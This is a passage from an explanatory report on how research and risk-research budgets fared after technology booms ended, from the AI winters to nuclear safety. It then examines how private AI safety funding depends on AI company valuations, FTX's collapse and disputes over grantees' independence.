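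Histories often say that British AI funding collapsed afterwards, but no reliable yearly series shows how far it fell. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that AI at Edinburgh had flourished after his report, with Michie moved "to the sidelines", though he had an obvious interest in saying so. In the same year, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a significant increase in Edinburgh's staff and facilities. In 1983, after fear of Japanese competition had changed ministers' priorities, Britain began the Alvey programme, which planned to spend £350 million on advanced computing, including AI, over five years, with £200 million coming from the government.

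### DARPA and the disputed first winter

The most important funder of AI was the Pentagon's research agency, now called the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In the usual story, researchers broke their promises and the agency "sobered up and began to cut AI funding", as Technology's Stories puts it. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes a milder change, in which the flow of DARPA's AI money to its three main university centres, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), "did not cease or even diminish much". But the agency demanded more reports and more tangible results.

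Politics explains a good deal of this. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to research with a direct military use. The law covered all of the Pentagon's research, so its effect on AI is weak evidence about AI's progress. Lighthill's report later prompted the Pentagon to appoint its own panel, which raised some of the same questions. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, and this hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had committed heavily to the field.

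DARPA did end one large AI programme because of how it judged the results. In 1971, it committed $3 million a year for five years to developing systems that could understand continuous speech. The systems were meant to handle a 1,000-word vocabulary, spoken in a quiet room by a few people about a restricted subject. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to this target and may have exceeded it, but DARPA and the researchers had not agreed in advance exactly how to test the systems. Some DARPA managers considered the programme a failure, and the agency did not fund the five-year sequel it had planned.

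The decision looks doubtful in hindsight. Dragon Systems based its speech-recognition software, the leading product of the late 1990s, on work from that programme. When DARPA returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984, it agreed on the tests with researchers beforehand.

Haigh argues that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership therefore grew by about 23 per cent a year during what people now call the worst of the winter, up from about 19 per cent a year between 1969 and 1973. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent over the nine years. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more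 common in books.

SIGART's membership is a measure of interest in AI rather than of research funding, since students and programmers could join while a famous laboratory lost its grants. Haigh accepts that the elite laboratories may have suffered. He suggests that their experience became the history of the whole field because their researchers later wrote the memoirs and gave the speeches. Interest in AI clearly rose in the 1970s, and the evidence shows that funding tightened, with some painful cuts but no general collapse. Haigh's case is therefore strong for the field as a whole, but not for every group within it, such as SRI's robot builders.

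### The boom and bust of the 1980s

Haigh has no doubt that the next AI winter happened. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, his article in Communications of the ACM, describes a boom in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules taken from interviews with human specialists. Dozens of companies sold them. The computer maker DEC said two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year.

Governments also invested in AI. Japan started its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason and converse, and American researchers presented it as a serious economic threat. DARPA responded with *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan for a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". The National Research Council puts the commitment at $1 billion over ten years, while the Los Angeles Times (1985) described a five-year, $600 million programme. The DARPA programme's test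 projects included a self-driving army vehicle and an automated assistant for pilots.

Yale's Drew McDermott warned in 1984 that the AI boom could end with the self-driving vehicles failing, Japan giving up and every start-up going bankrupt. He said some people called this an "AI winter", by analogy with nuclear winter.

Much of the prediction came true. DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed the market for specialised AI computers. Companies that had bought expert systems to save on experts had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff doing this.

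Federal spending data are available for 1984 to 1988 and show a more gradual change than the stories do. The figures below come from the National Research Council.

| US federal spending on AI research ($ million) | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI research, including Strategic Computing | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Basic research funded by DARPA | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
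| Basic research funded by other agencies | 22.5 | 29 | 40.5 | 41.5 | 50 |

DARPA cut its funding for basic AI research by $8 million in 1988, but other agencies added $8.5 million, most of it from outside the Pentagon. A field with several funders can survive cuts by one of them, but AI researchers could not have counted on other funders to make up the loss in 1970.

The evidence for the following years is patchier. The DARPA budget that covered basic AI research, among other things, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. But DARPA also spent about $60 million in 1995 on an applied programme for intelligent systems and software. The *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, which covers the years up to 1993, attributes a fall in AI research to cuts in the whole military budget. The Cold War was ending, so some of the money would probably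 have been cut even if expert systems had succeeded. The same assessment found that sales by independent AI companies more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, although dozens of companies came and went.

The winter was hardest on the AI methods that had been most fashionable. DARPA moved some of its money to other technologies, but it also began new work in AI. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that Strategic Computing disappeared into a programme for supercomputers and networks after about 1990, but that it is misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure. In November 1988, DARPA announced $33 million over 17 months for neural networks, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. Most AI textbooks of the period ignored or dismissed neural networks, which are the approach behind today's AI systems.

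The record is incomplete partly because DARPA was sensitive about the programme. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) explains that the agency commissioned the history and then withdrew its support. DARPA's new computing director feared that a favourable account would look like a whitewash and that a critical one would help the agency's enemies. Roland and Shiman never got full access to its files.

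Japan's government spent somewhat more than ¥50 billion on the Fifth Generation project and ended it in the early 1990s without the promised breakthrough. It then started another ten-year programme, Real World Computing, which included neural networks. In McDermott's worst case, the government would have given up on advanced computing.

None of these programmes had a separate budget for studying the dangers of AI. The AI winters can therefore show how officials treat a disappointing technology, but not how they treat research into its risks.

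### Computing research after the dot-com crash

The dot-com crash is a better parallel for an AI crash because it began with share prices. In December 2002, two months after the Nasdaq Composite reached its lowest point, President George W. Bush signed into law a plan to double the NSF's budget in five years. The NSF is the main American funder of university computer science and also funds many other subjects. Legislators would probably not have passed this law if the crash had convinced them that research was a waste of money.

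In 2002, Congress authorised a budget of about $9.8 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2007, up from about $4.8 billion in 2002. An authorisation law only sets how much Congress may spend, and a separate appropriation each year provides the money. For 2007, Congress provided about $5.9 billion, 40 per cent less than it had authorised. Tax cuts, wars and budget deficits are more likely reasons for the shortfall than lingering anger about the crash in internet shares. Spending by the NSF's computing division rose through the crash, from about $390 million in 2000 to about $600 million in 2004.

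DARPA's support for university computer science fell from $214 million in 2001 to $123 million in 2004, according to figures that *The New York Times* published in April 2005. The dot-com crash is an unlikely cause, because DARPA's total spending on computer science rose over the same period, from $546 million to $583 million. After the attacks of September 2001, the agency moved towards classified work and shorter projects with early deadlines, which suited companies better than universities. Congress had also cancelled some of DARPA's programmes, including a plan to search for terrorists in large collections of personal data.

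Students reacted to the crash much more strongly than the government did. The share of new American undergraduates who planned to major in computer science fell by more than 60 per cent between 2000 and 2004. A crash can therefore reduce the supply of researchers even when public research money holds up.

### Clean energy after the venture boom

American venture capital firms invested more than $25 billion in clean-energy start-ups between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it, according to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (2016) by Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues. Cheap natural gas and an influx of cheap Chinese solar panels ruined many of the companies. The technology was improving quickly at the time, and the falling panel prices that hurt American manufacturers benefited anyone who wanted to install solar power.

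The solar company Solyndra went bankrupt in September 2011, after the Department of Energy had guaranteed it a $535 million loan. Republicans in Congress made the company a symbol of wasteful government support.

The department's office for renewable energy and energy efficiency received about $2.2 billion in 2010, excluding a huge one-off sum from the 2009 economic stimulus law. Its budget fell to about $1.7 billion in 2013 but recovered to above $2 billion by 2016. The fall of nearly a quarter is the clearest case here of a public research budget dropping after investors lost money, though the office also pays for work other than research. The cause is uncertain, because Republicans had won the House in November 2010, before Solyndra failed, and a general limit on federal spending cut most departments' budgets in 2013.

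Politicians who turn against companies may still support research in the same field. The budget of ARPA-E, a small agency that applies DARPA's methods to energy research, rose from $180 million in 2011 to $275 million in 2012 and about $290 million in 2016. Both parties in Congress found the early research that ARPA-E funded easier to defend than the loan Solyndra had received to build a factory.

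### Was research on risks cut first?

**The genome project.** In 1988, James Watson, the first head of the Human Genome Project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), promised to spend part of its budget on the ethical, legal and social questions that genetics would raise. The programme to study these questions started in 1990. It soon received 5 per cent of the NIH's genome budget, and Congress made that share a legal minimum in 1993, though the law let the director spend less if too few good proposals arrived.

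Shares in genomics companies crashed in 2000. Celera, the company that raced the public project to read the human genome, lost more than 90 per cent of its peak value within about two years. But Congress was doubling the NIH's budget at the time, and funding for its genome institute rose from about $336 million in 2000 to about $465 million in 2003. The law reserved a minimum share of the institute's funding for ethics research, so money for that research could rise too. By 2014, the ethics programme had spent more than $300 million.

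The arithmetic of a fixed share is simple. If B is the institute's budget and s is the share, the risk programme receives

R = s × B

so a 30 per cent cut to B means a 30 per cent cut to R. The rule stops managers from sacrificing ethics research to save laboratories, but it gives no protection against a cut to both. The genome institute never faced a severe cut after the crash, so its history doesn't show how well the rule would survive one.

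Guaranteed funding also doesn't ensure that research has influence. A congressional committee complained in 1992 that the programme had no clear way to turn its findings into policy.

The United States started a national nanotechnology programme in 2001 for research on materials and devices measured in billionths of a metre. Officials at the National Science Foundation forecast a trillion-dollar market by 2015. Investors' enthusiasm faded before then, and in August 2004 Nanosys, one of the best-known companies, cancelled its plan to list its shares.

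Federal nanotechnology spending grew until 2010, when it reached about $1.9 billion, and then declined. Spending on its environmental, health and safety effects grew from about $35 million in 2005, or 3 per cent of the total, to about $100 million in 2012, or more than 5 per cent. This spending was still rising after the total had started to fall. Campaigners had asked for 10 per cent of the total, but Congress never set a fixed share.

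Some of this may not really have been risk research. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the 119 projects that agencies had reported as safety research for 2006 and found that 22 of them, with about a fifth of the money, were not mainly about risk. Some of the 22 studied how to use nanotechnology to clean up pollution. Requiring a fixed share for risk research could have made this worse, because an agency that has to reach 10 per cent can relabel projects more easily than it can start new ones.

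**Nuclear power.** The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, electricity companies were ordering reactors faster than ever, and the commission's reactor division gave priority to a new design, the breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses. Safety researchers at the national laboratories complained that the breeder was taking money and staff from their work. Small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971 gave them reason to worry, because emergency cooling water failed to reach a model of the reactor core. A larger test reactor for studying such accidents, planned since the early 1960s, did not run its first nuclear test until December 1978.

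This is the clearest example of officials neglecting risk research, and it happened at the height of the boom. The commission had enough money, but its leaders cared more about a project that competed with safety research, and bad safety results could have embarrassed the industry they were supposed to promote.

Public hearings exposed the problem in 1972. The next year, the Atomic Energy Commission's new head, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research out of the reactor division. Congress then abolished the commission, and in January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, with a research office that the law required. Another agency took over promoting nuclear power.

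Reactor orders collapsed at about the same time, as demand for electricity slowed and construction costs rose. The regulator's research budget nevertheless grew from less than $100 million a year in the mid-1970s to roughly $200 million in the early 1980s. Inflation accounts for some of the increase. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 also made safety research much harder to cut.

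By the late 1980s, the research budget had fallen to about half its peak. A National Academies report, *Revitalizing Nuclear Safety Research*, warned of the decline in 1986. From 1991, the law made reactor owners pay nearly all of the regulator's costs through fees, which gave them a reason to oppose expensive research. A separate institution had protected safety research from competition with the breeder reactor, but it could not stop Congress and the industry from losing interest as memories of the accident faded.

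Officials did not clearly cut risk research first in any of these three cases when investors or customers lost enthusiasm. Genome ethics research had a guaranteed share of a growing budget, nanotechnology safety research gained a larger share of a shrinking one, and funding for reactor safety research grew for several years after reactor orders had collapsed. One reason may be that what people have already built still carries risks after enthusiasm fades. For example, the owners of existing reactors still had to run them safely when nobody was ordering new ones.

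Three American programmes are a small sample, and because governments funded all of them, they provide little evidence about private donors, whose ability to give may disappear with their wealth. A legal minimum share of the budget is most useful when managers might otherwise move money to more exciting work. A separate institution is more useful when honest results could embarrass the people who control the budget, as they could at the Atomic Energy Commission.

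In the table, "no separate budget" means the programme had no identifiable budget for risk research, and "no yearly series" means consistent annual figures are missing.

| Boom | Disappointment | Research budget | Risk-research budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, United States, 1954–1966 | ALPAC report, 1966 | About $20 million over ten years by ALPAC's count; little for about 20 years afterwards; no yearly series after 1965 | No separate budget |
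| AI in Britain, 1960s | Lighthill report, 1973 | Cuts reported at Edinburgh; no yearly series | No separate budget |
| DARPA's AI research, 1960s | Speech programme ended, robotics cut, 1970s | Main universities' funding "did not … diminish much"; no yearly series | No separate budget |
| Expert systems and Strategic Computing, United States, 1980s | Market collapse and abandoned projects from 1987 | All federal AI research: $106 million in 1984, $274 million in 1988; incomplete afterwards | No separate budget |
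| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982 to early 1990s | No promised breakthrough | Somewhat over ¥50 billion in total; a new computing programme followed | No separate budget |
| Internet companies, United States, late 1990s | Share prices crashed, 2000–2002 | NSF computing: about $390 million in 2000, $600 million in 2004; DARPA's university funding fell for other reasons | No yearly series |
| Clean energy, United States, 2006–2011 | Start-ups failed; Solyndra bankrupt, 2011 | Renewables and efficiency office: $2.2 billion in 2010, $1.7 billion in 2013, above $2 billion by 2016 | No yearly series |
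| Genomics, United States, late 1990s | Share prices crashed from 2000 | Genome institute: $336 million in 2000, $465 million in 2003 | Legal minimum of 5 per cent; more than $300 million spent by 2014 |
| Nanotechnology, United States, early 2000s | Nanosys listing cancelled, 2004; federal total declined after 2010 | $1.2 billion in 2005, $1.9 billion in 2010, slightly less in 2012 | About $35 million in 2005, $100 million in 2012; 2006 figure overstated by about a fifth |
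| Nuclear power, United States, 1965–1974 | Reactor orders collapsed from 1974 | No yearly series comparable with the safety figures | Squeezed during the boom; under $100 million in the mid-1970s, about $200 million in the early 1980s, about half that by the late 1980s |

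## Private funding for AI safety and its dependence on AI company valuations

Private money for AI safety has come mostly from a few technology fortunes, built on Facebook shares, cryptocurrency and, increasingly, stakes in AI companies. How much a fall in AI valuations would reduce safety funding depends on what the donors own, how they set their annual giving, and whether the reported sums have been granted or only pledged.

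### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest private funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. In early 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety.

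Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, but most of that went to causes other than AI safety, such as global health and animal welfare. Its grants for technical AI safety research rose from about $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. About half of this is a one-off $1 billion for global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, so AI safety's share is at most about half of the total and probably much less.

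Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives smaller sums but has been giving for longer than most. His donations paid for about $23 million of grants in 2022, $44 million in 2023 and $51 million in 2024, much of it for work on AI risk. For several years up to 2024, he tied his giving to a market price, promising grants worth at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether. He exceeded the minimum each time. Tallinn also led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. He has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety.

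The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns about a quarter of the company. That stake was worth around $220 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, but the foundation can't easily sell it while the company is unlisted. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year and has committed $25 billion over an unspecified period. The money is for both disease research and "AI resilience" (helping society withstand the risks of AI), so only part of it counts as safety funding.

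Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company, a promise worth $112 billion at the price of November's share sale. Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares. But many of its 5,300 employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so this money has barely started to arrive.

The value of the founders' pledge rises and falls with Anthropic's valuation. The pledge was worth about $38 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, roughly a third of its value at the listing. The same shares would have been worth about $100 billion at their lowest price on 25 November and $163 billion eight days later. The pledge isn't legally binding and doesn't commit the founders to fund AI safety. WFTV reports that at least one of them plans to donate to a government savings scheme for American children.

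Anthropic has promised 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund for the "public good". The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy* put the value at $75 billion to $100 billion in October, based on the valuations investors were then discussing. The fund can give money to nonprofits or directly to groups of people, and its stated purpose doesn't reserve any of the money for safety.

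### Money spent, promised and projected

The largest figure in the discussion, $40 billion a year, comes from a May 2026 estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for charity. Giving away 10 per cent of that each year would come to $37 billion. Berger rounded this to "$40-ish billion" when Smith asked him what American philanthropy would look like after OpenAI and Anthropic went public. He meant all new giving, for any cause, and only if donors spent as fast as Ransohoff had assumed.

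Two months earlier, in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger had warned that both the valuations and the rate of giving were highly uncertain. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, pointed out in the same discussion that wealthy donors in earlier booms gave away only about 1 to 1.5 per cent of their wealth a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year, less than a sixth of Ransohoff's figure. But Reich thought the new donors might give much faster if they really expected AI to transform the world within ten years.

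Even money that donors have irrevocably given away may not reach a charity soon. Many wealthy people use donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor a tax deduction immediately and let them choose the charities later. American law sets no deadline for paying the money out. Reich called these funds a scandal because the money can sit in them for years. Berger was less worried, because on average they seem to pay out around 20 per cent a year. Reich accepted that industry reports gave similar averages, but said that some accounts pay out almost nothing, which the averages don't show.

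The table separates what these funders have done from what they have promised. Spent money has gone to grantees, committed money has been formally approved by an organisation, pledged money depends on a personal promise, and projected money is somebody's estimate.

| Money | Amount | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, since 2014 | More than $8 billion | Spent | Many causes; over $140 million for technical AI safety in 2025 |
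| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | $2 billion | Partly spent, the rest planned | About half for global health; AI safety shares the rest with other causes |
| Jaan Tallinn, 2024 | About $51 million | Spent | Largely AI and other major risks |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | At least $1 billion | Planned | Disease research, AI resilience and other work |
| OpenAI Foundation, no deadline | $25 billion | Committed | Disease research and AI resilience |
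| Anthropic's public benefit fund | $75 billion at the listing valuation | Committed, in shares | The "public good" |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at the listing price | Pledged | Whatever each founder chooses |
| All new AI donors together | About $40 billion a year | Projected | Any charitable cause |

Current safety grants are tiny compared with the amounts in the lower rows. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Coefficient's Julian Hazell (2026) estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide choose AI safety grants and together direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He expected the total to exceed $1 billion soon. At $1 billion a year, even 60 people would each have to place an average of about $17 million.

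Some of the new wealth has already gone to causes other than AI safety, including about $40 million that donors connected with the AI industry gave to improve the lives of farm animals in the first seven months of 2026, according to Fore (2026), in *A tech podcast inspired AI workers to donate $40 million*. Much of the interest followed a single podcast interview, which suggests that it is hard to predict what several thousand newly rich people will support.

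### The collapse of FTX in 2022

One large funder of AI safety has already lost its money almost overnight. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. It aimed to give at least $100 million that year and said it might give up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, for AI safety, pandemic prevention and several other causes.

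On 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's entire staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. Some of the people affected had left their jobs to start safety projects. They and the many others who had joined the field because of FTX now had to compete for roughly as much money as there had been before it.

Charities that had already received their grants could also lose the money, because it might have belonged to FTX's customers. Effective Ventures, then the parent organisation of 80,000 Hours, agreed to repay about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team, decided to return a grant of $1.25 million. FTX's new managers also went to court for records of $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research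 and advocacy nonprofit.

Other funders helped some grantees but didn't replace the lost money quickly. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people whose FTX grants had failed, but it also paused most new commitments in related fields while it worked out how to choose among many more applicants with less money than it had expected. Its donors had become poorer that year because Meta's shares fell by almost two-thirds. Open Philanthropy gave GiveWell's charities $350 million in 2022 instead of the $500 million it had tentatively planned, partly because its assets had shrunk. This is direct evidence that funders give less when their donors' wealth falls, although the cut was to global health rather than AI safety.

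By the time funding recovered, there were too few grantmakers to spend it quickly. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged in an online discussion that this shortage had held back spending for a year or two. He added that his team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. No consistent yearly total exists for the whole field, so it is unclear exactly when other donors had replaced FTX's funding. Coefficient's technical safety grants didn't grow sharply until 2025, more than two years after the bankruptcy.

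FTX's failure makes it easier to separate the effect of a donor's wealth from the effect of beliefs about AI, because it had nothing to do with AI's prospects. OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than three weeks later, and interest in AI rose sharply while the safety field was losing one of its richest donors.

An AI crash would do less damage to each donor's grantees than FTX's collapse did, because shares that lose 80 per cent of their value are still worth something and a charity can keep an honest donor's past gifts. But FTX's collapse mainly ruined one major donor, while an AI crash would hit several at once and leave fewer of them able to rescue other donors' grantees.

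Saving more of the money might have helped. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, discussing Anthropic's future donors, thought people should have followed the economist Philip Trammell, who argued for investing money until a more important time. But savings held by FTX itself would have disappeared with the company, and Effective Ventures' repayment shows that moving the money to a charity didn't fully protect it. To be safe, a reserve has to be outside the donor's business and legally beyond the reach of its creditors.

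### How much a crash would cut grants

A funder's loss in a crash depends on what it owns. Multiply the share of capital in each kind of asset by how far that asset falls, then add the results:

fall in capital = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃

where w is the share of capital in each asset and d is the fall in its price. Consider an invented funder with 50 per cent of its capital in AI shares, 30 per cent in other shares and 20 per cent in cash. If AI shares fall by 80 per cent and other shares by 30 per cent, the calculation is

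(0.50 × 0.80) + (0.30 × 0.30) + (0.20 × 0) = 0.49

so the funder loses 49 per cent of its capital. Most of that comes from the AI shares, which account for 40 of the 49 points.

How far grants fall depends on the funder's spending rule. If the funder gives away a fixed share of its current capital, a 49 per cent fall in capital reduces grants by 49 per cent. Many universities and foundations smooth their spending by basing it on their average capital over several years. With a three-year average, capital of 100, 100 and 51 gives an average of about 84, so grants fall by only 16 per cent in the first year.

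The next table is for a funder that starts with $100 million and gives away 10 per cent a year, assuming that prices neither recover nor fall further. It does not subtract the grants from the remaining capital.

| Spending rule | Before the crash | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of current capital | $10.0m | $5.1m (−49%) | $5.1m (−49%) | $5.1m (−49%) |
| 10% of the three-year average | $10.0m | $8.4m (−16%) | $6.7m (−33%) | $5.1m (−49%) |

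Averaging doesn't prevent the cut, but it gives grantees two more years to find other money or shrink gradually. In the meantime, the funder spends a larger share of its reduced assets, giving away about 16 per cent of what it has left in the first year.

Outsiders cannot properly do this calculation for the main funders. According to WFTV, a spokesperson told *The New York Times* that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit personally, but didn't name the nonprofit. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claimed in a social media post that Good Ventures holds the stake, that it grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that it now makes up most of the foundation's portfolio.

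The growth is plausible, because Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixteenfold between March 2025 and its last private funding round. The rest is unverified. Even if Anthropic shares make up most of the foundation's assets, the couple also gives from a personal fortune outside it. That fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company is now one of the biggest spenders on AI, so some of it may also depend on AI valuations.

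TNW describes outside scrutiny of AI as "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that the budget for checking AI companies will rise and fall with their share prices. This exaggerates the dependence so far, since Facebook money has paid for most of Coefficient's grants, but it describes future funding much more accurately. Anthropic's founders presumably have most of their wealth in the company, so an 80 per cent fall in its share price would reduce what they can give by nearly as much.

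An 80 per cent fall from the listing price would still leave Anthropic valued at about $300 billion, not far below its valuation in February 2026. The founders' pledge would then be worth about $22 billion, nearly three times what Coefficient has given to all causes in its history. If a shortage of grantmakers limits safety grants, as it did for Open Philanthropy, donors could lose a lot of wealth before they had to give less.

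Organisations that expand before new donations arrive are most at risk. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) invites applications from new global health funds that could attract and spend $100 million or more from other donors over several years. Coefficient Giving describes its own extra giving as a temporary surge, intended partly to prepare for new donors. A safety organisation that hired staff in expectation of such donors would face much the same problem as FTX's grantees if they never came.

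### Should donors sell before a crash?

Safety funders were discussing this risk before November's market fall. In October, Austin Chen, a co-founder of the charitable funding platform Manifund, wrote some questions for a strategy meeting and collected comments from about five people. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80 per cent of their valuation or revenue within two years. One commenter's instinct was that the chance was "not that low"; they reported an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude but would have guessed higher themselves.

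The anonymous comments show that some people who advise on safety grants took a crash seriously while AI valuations were close to their peak, but there are too few comments to show how common that view was. The estimate from Anthropic's own model is poor evidence about Anthropic. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the OpenAI Foundation and the employees of AI companies, were heavily exposed to AI.

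Another commenter wondered whether the loss would matter, because money for safety might be much less useful after a crash. That would be true if AI had stopped improving, but not if the crash had financial causes. Chen raised the worse possibility that the American government shuts down Anthropic in favour of a rival. Anthropic's donors would then lose their wealth while others continued to develop AI.

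The same distinction affects Tallinn's policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. Charitable investors call this mission hedging. A donor buys assets that should gain value when a problem gets worse, and so has more to spend when the problem is most urgent. AI shares are a good hedge if their prices follow AI's capabilities, but the market falls of 2026 suggest that they often don't.

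If the funder in the earlier example had moved half of its AI shares into cash before the crash, it would have lost 29 per cent of its capital instead of 49 per cent. If AI shares had doubled instead, it would have gained 25 per cent instead of 50. A donor who cared only about the average outcome and expected AI shares to keep rising would keep them. But the first $100 million of safety grants probably does more good than the tenth, because funders choose the best projects first. For a field that relies on a few donors, avoiding a collapse in funding is therefore worth giving up some gains.

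*Most donors get risk wrong* reaches a similar conclusion, advising large donors to take more risk with their grants and less with the wealth that pays for them. Anthropic's employees had a chance to reduce the risk to their wealth in April 2026 by selling some of their shares, but so many kept them that the buyers could not get as many as they wanted. The article acknowledges that holding paid off, because investors soon valued the company at $965 billion.

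FTX is an even more extreme example of the cost of selling. It had bought Anthropic shares for about $500 million, and its bankruptcy managers sold them in 2024 for roughly $1.3 billion to repay creditors. Anthropic was then worth less than $20 billion, compared with $1.5 trillion at its listing. The managers were right to sell, since creditors needed the money and nobody could have counted on such a rise. Still, the size of the missed gain may make donors reluctant to diversify.

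The tax system makes it cheaper to diversify by donating shares. As Berger noted in the Asterisk discussion, an American who donates shares that have risen in value avoids capital gains tax on them. The charity or donor-advised fund that receives them can then sell them and hold something safer. Donor-advised funds, which Reich criticised for keeping money from charities, could therefore protect that money from an AI crash if the donor lets the fund sell the shares and eventually grants the proceeds to charities. Most of Anthropic's employees can't begin diversifying this way until the restrictions on their shares end in the spring.

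### The dispute over independence

Safety organisations that rely on AI wealth may also be reluctant to criticise the companies it comes from. The Center for AI Safety made this argument in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, published on 24 November, five days after Anthropic's listing. It claims that Anthropic's leadership built most of the AI safety field and "is roughly its sole funder", and that researchers hold back criticism for fear of losing grants or jobs.

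CAIS had just led a public statement, headed "MisAnthropic", that accused Anthropic of racing towards superintelligence and weakening its safety commitments. More than 1,000 people signed it. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the signatories included Nobel laureates and a co-founder of Hugging Face, as well as people who want AI to advance faster.

The "sole funder" claim is wrong about the money spent so far. Most of it came from Moskovitz, Tuna, Tallinn and, briefly, Bankman-Fried, who all invested in Anthropic but are not part of its leadership. CAIS has a stronger case about personal ties and future funding. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. If Anthropic's founders keep even part of their pledge, they could soon provide more money for AI safety than everyone else combined.

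Self-censorship is hard to measure because nobody can count the criticism people decided not to publish. In a rare first-hand account, a commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* described feeling a pull, even after FTX's collapse, not to insult Bankman-Fried in case he became influential again.

There was also plenty of open criticism of Anthropic in autumn 2026. METR questioned the methods in one of the company's risk reports, although it agreed that the risk was low. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes how Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode attacked the company's position on a leaked draft bill, and how Dario Amodei answered him at length. 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) lists a November article that complained of "a counterproductive AI bill" and encouraged people to make trouble for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Coefficient has long been the main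 funder of 80,000 Hours. These examples show that critics were not generally silent, but they come from well-known people and organisations, who risk less than a junior researcher applying for a first grant.

Bass makes nearly the opposite accusation. He argues that the rising value of Anthropic's shares funds groups that spread alarm about AI, that this alarm makes Anthropic's models seem powerful, and that METR can't be independent because its funders need Anthropic to succeed. He doesn't say how much of METR's budget comes from those funders, and his claim that METR is on Anthropic's "payroll" conflicts with METR's statement that it takes no payment for its risk assessments.

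CAIS expects AI money to make grantees too gentle with Anthropic, and Bass expects it to make them too alarmed about AI. A grantee could be both. But if both accusations are taken seriously, bias is very hard to detect from the findings alone, because a reassuring report would fit CAIS's accusation and a frightening one would fit Bass's.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and the media, has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of AI or a halt to its development. She traced much of their funding to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Fortune (2025) reports that her total is more than $1 billion, and that David Sacks used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Open Philanthropy, which she identified as by far the largest donor, disputed this.

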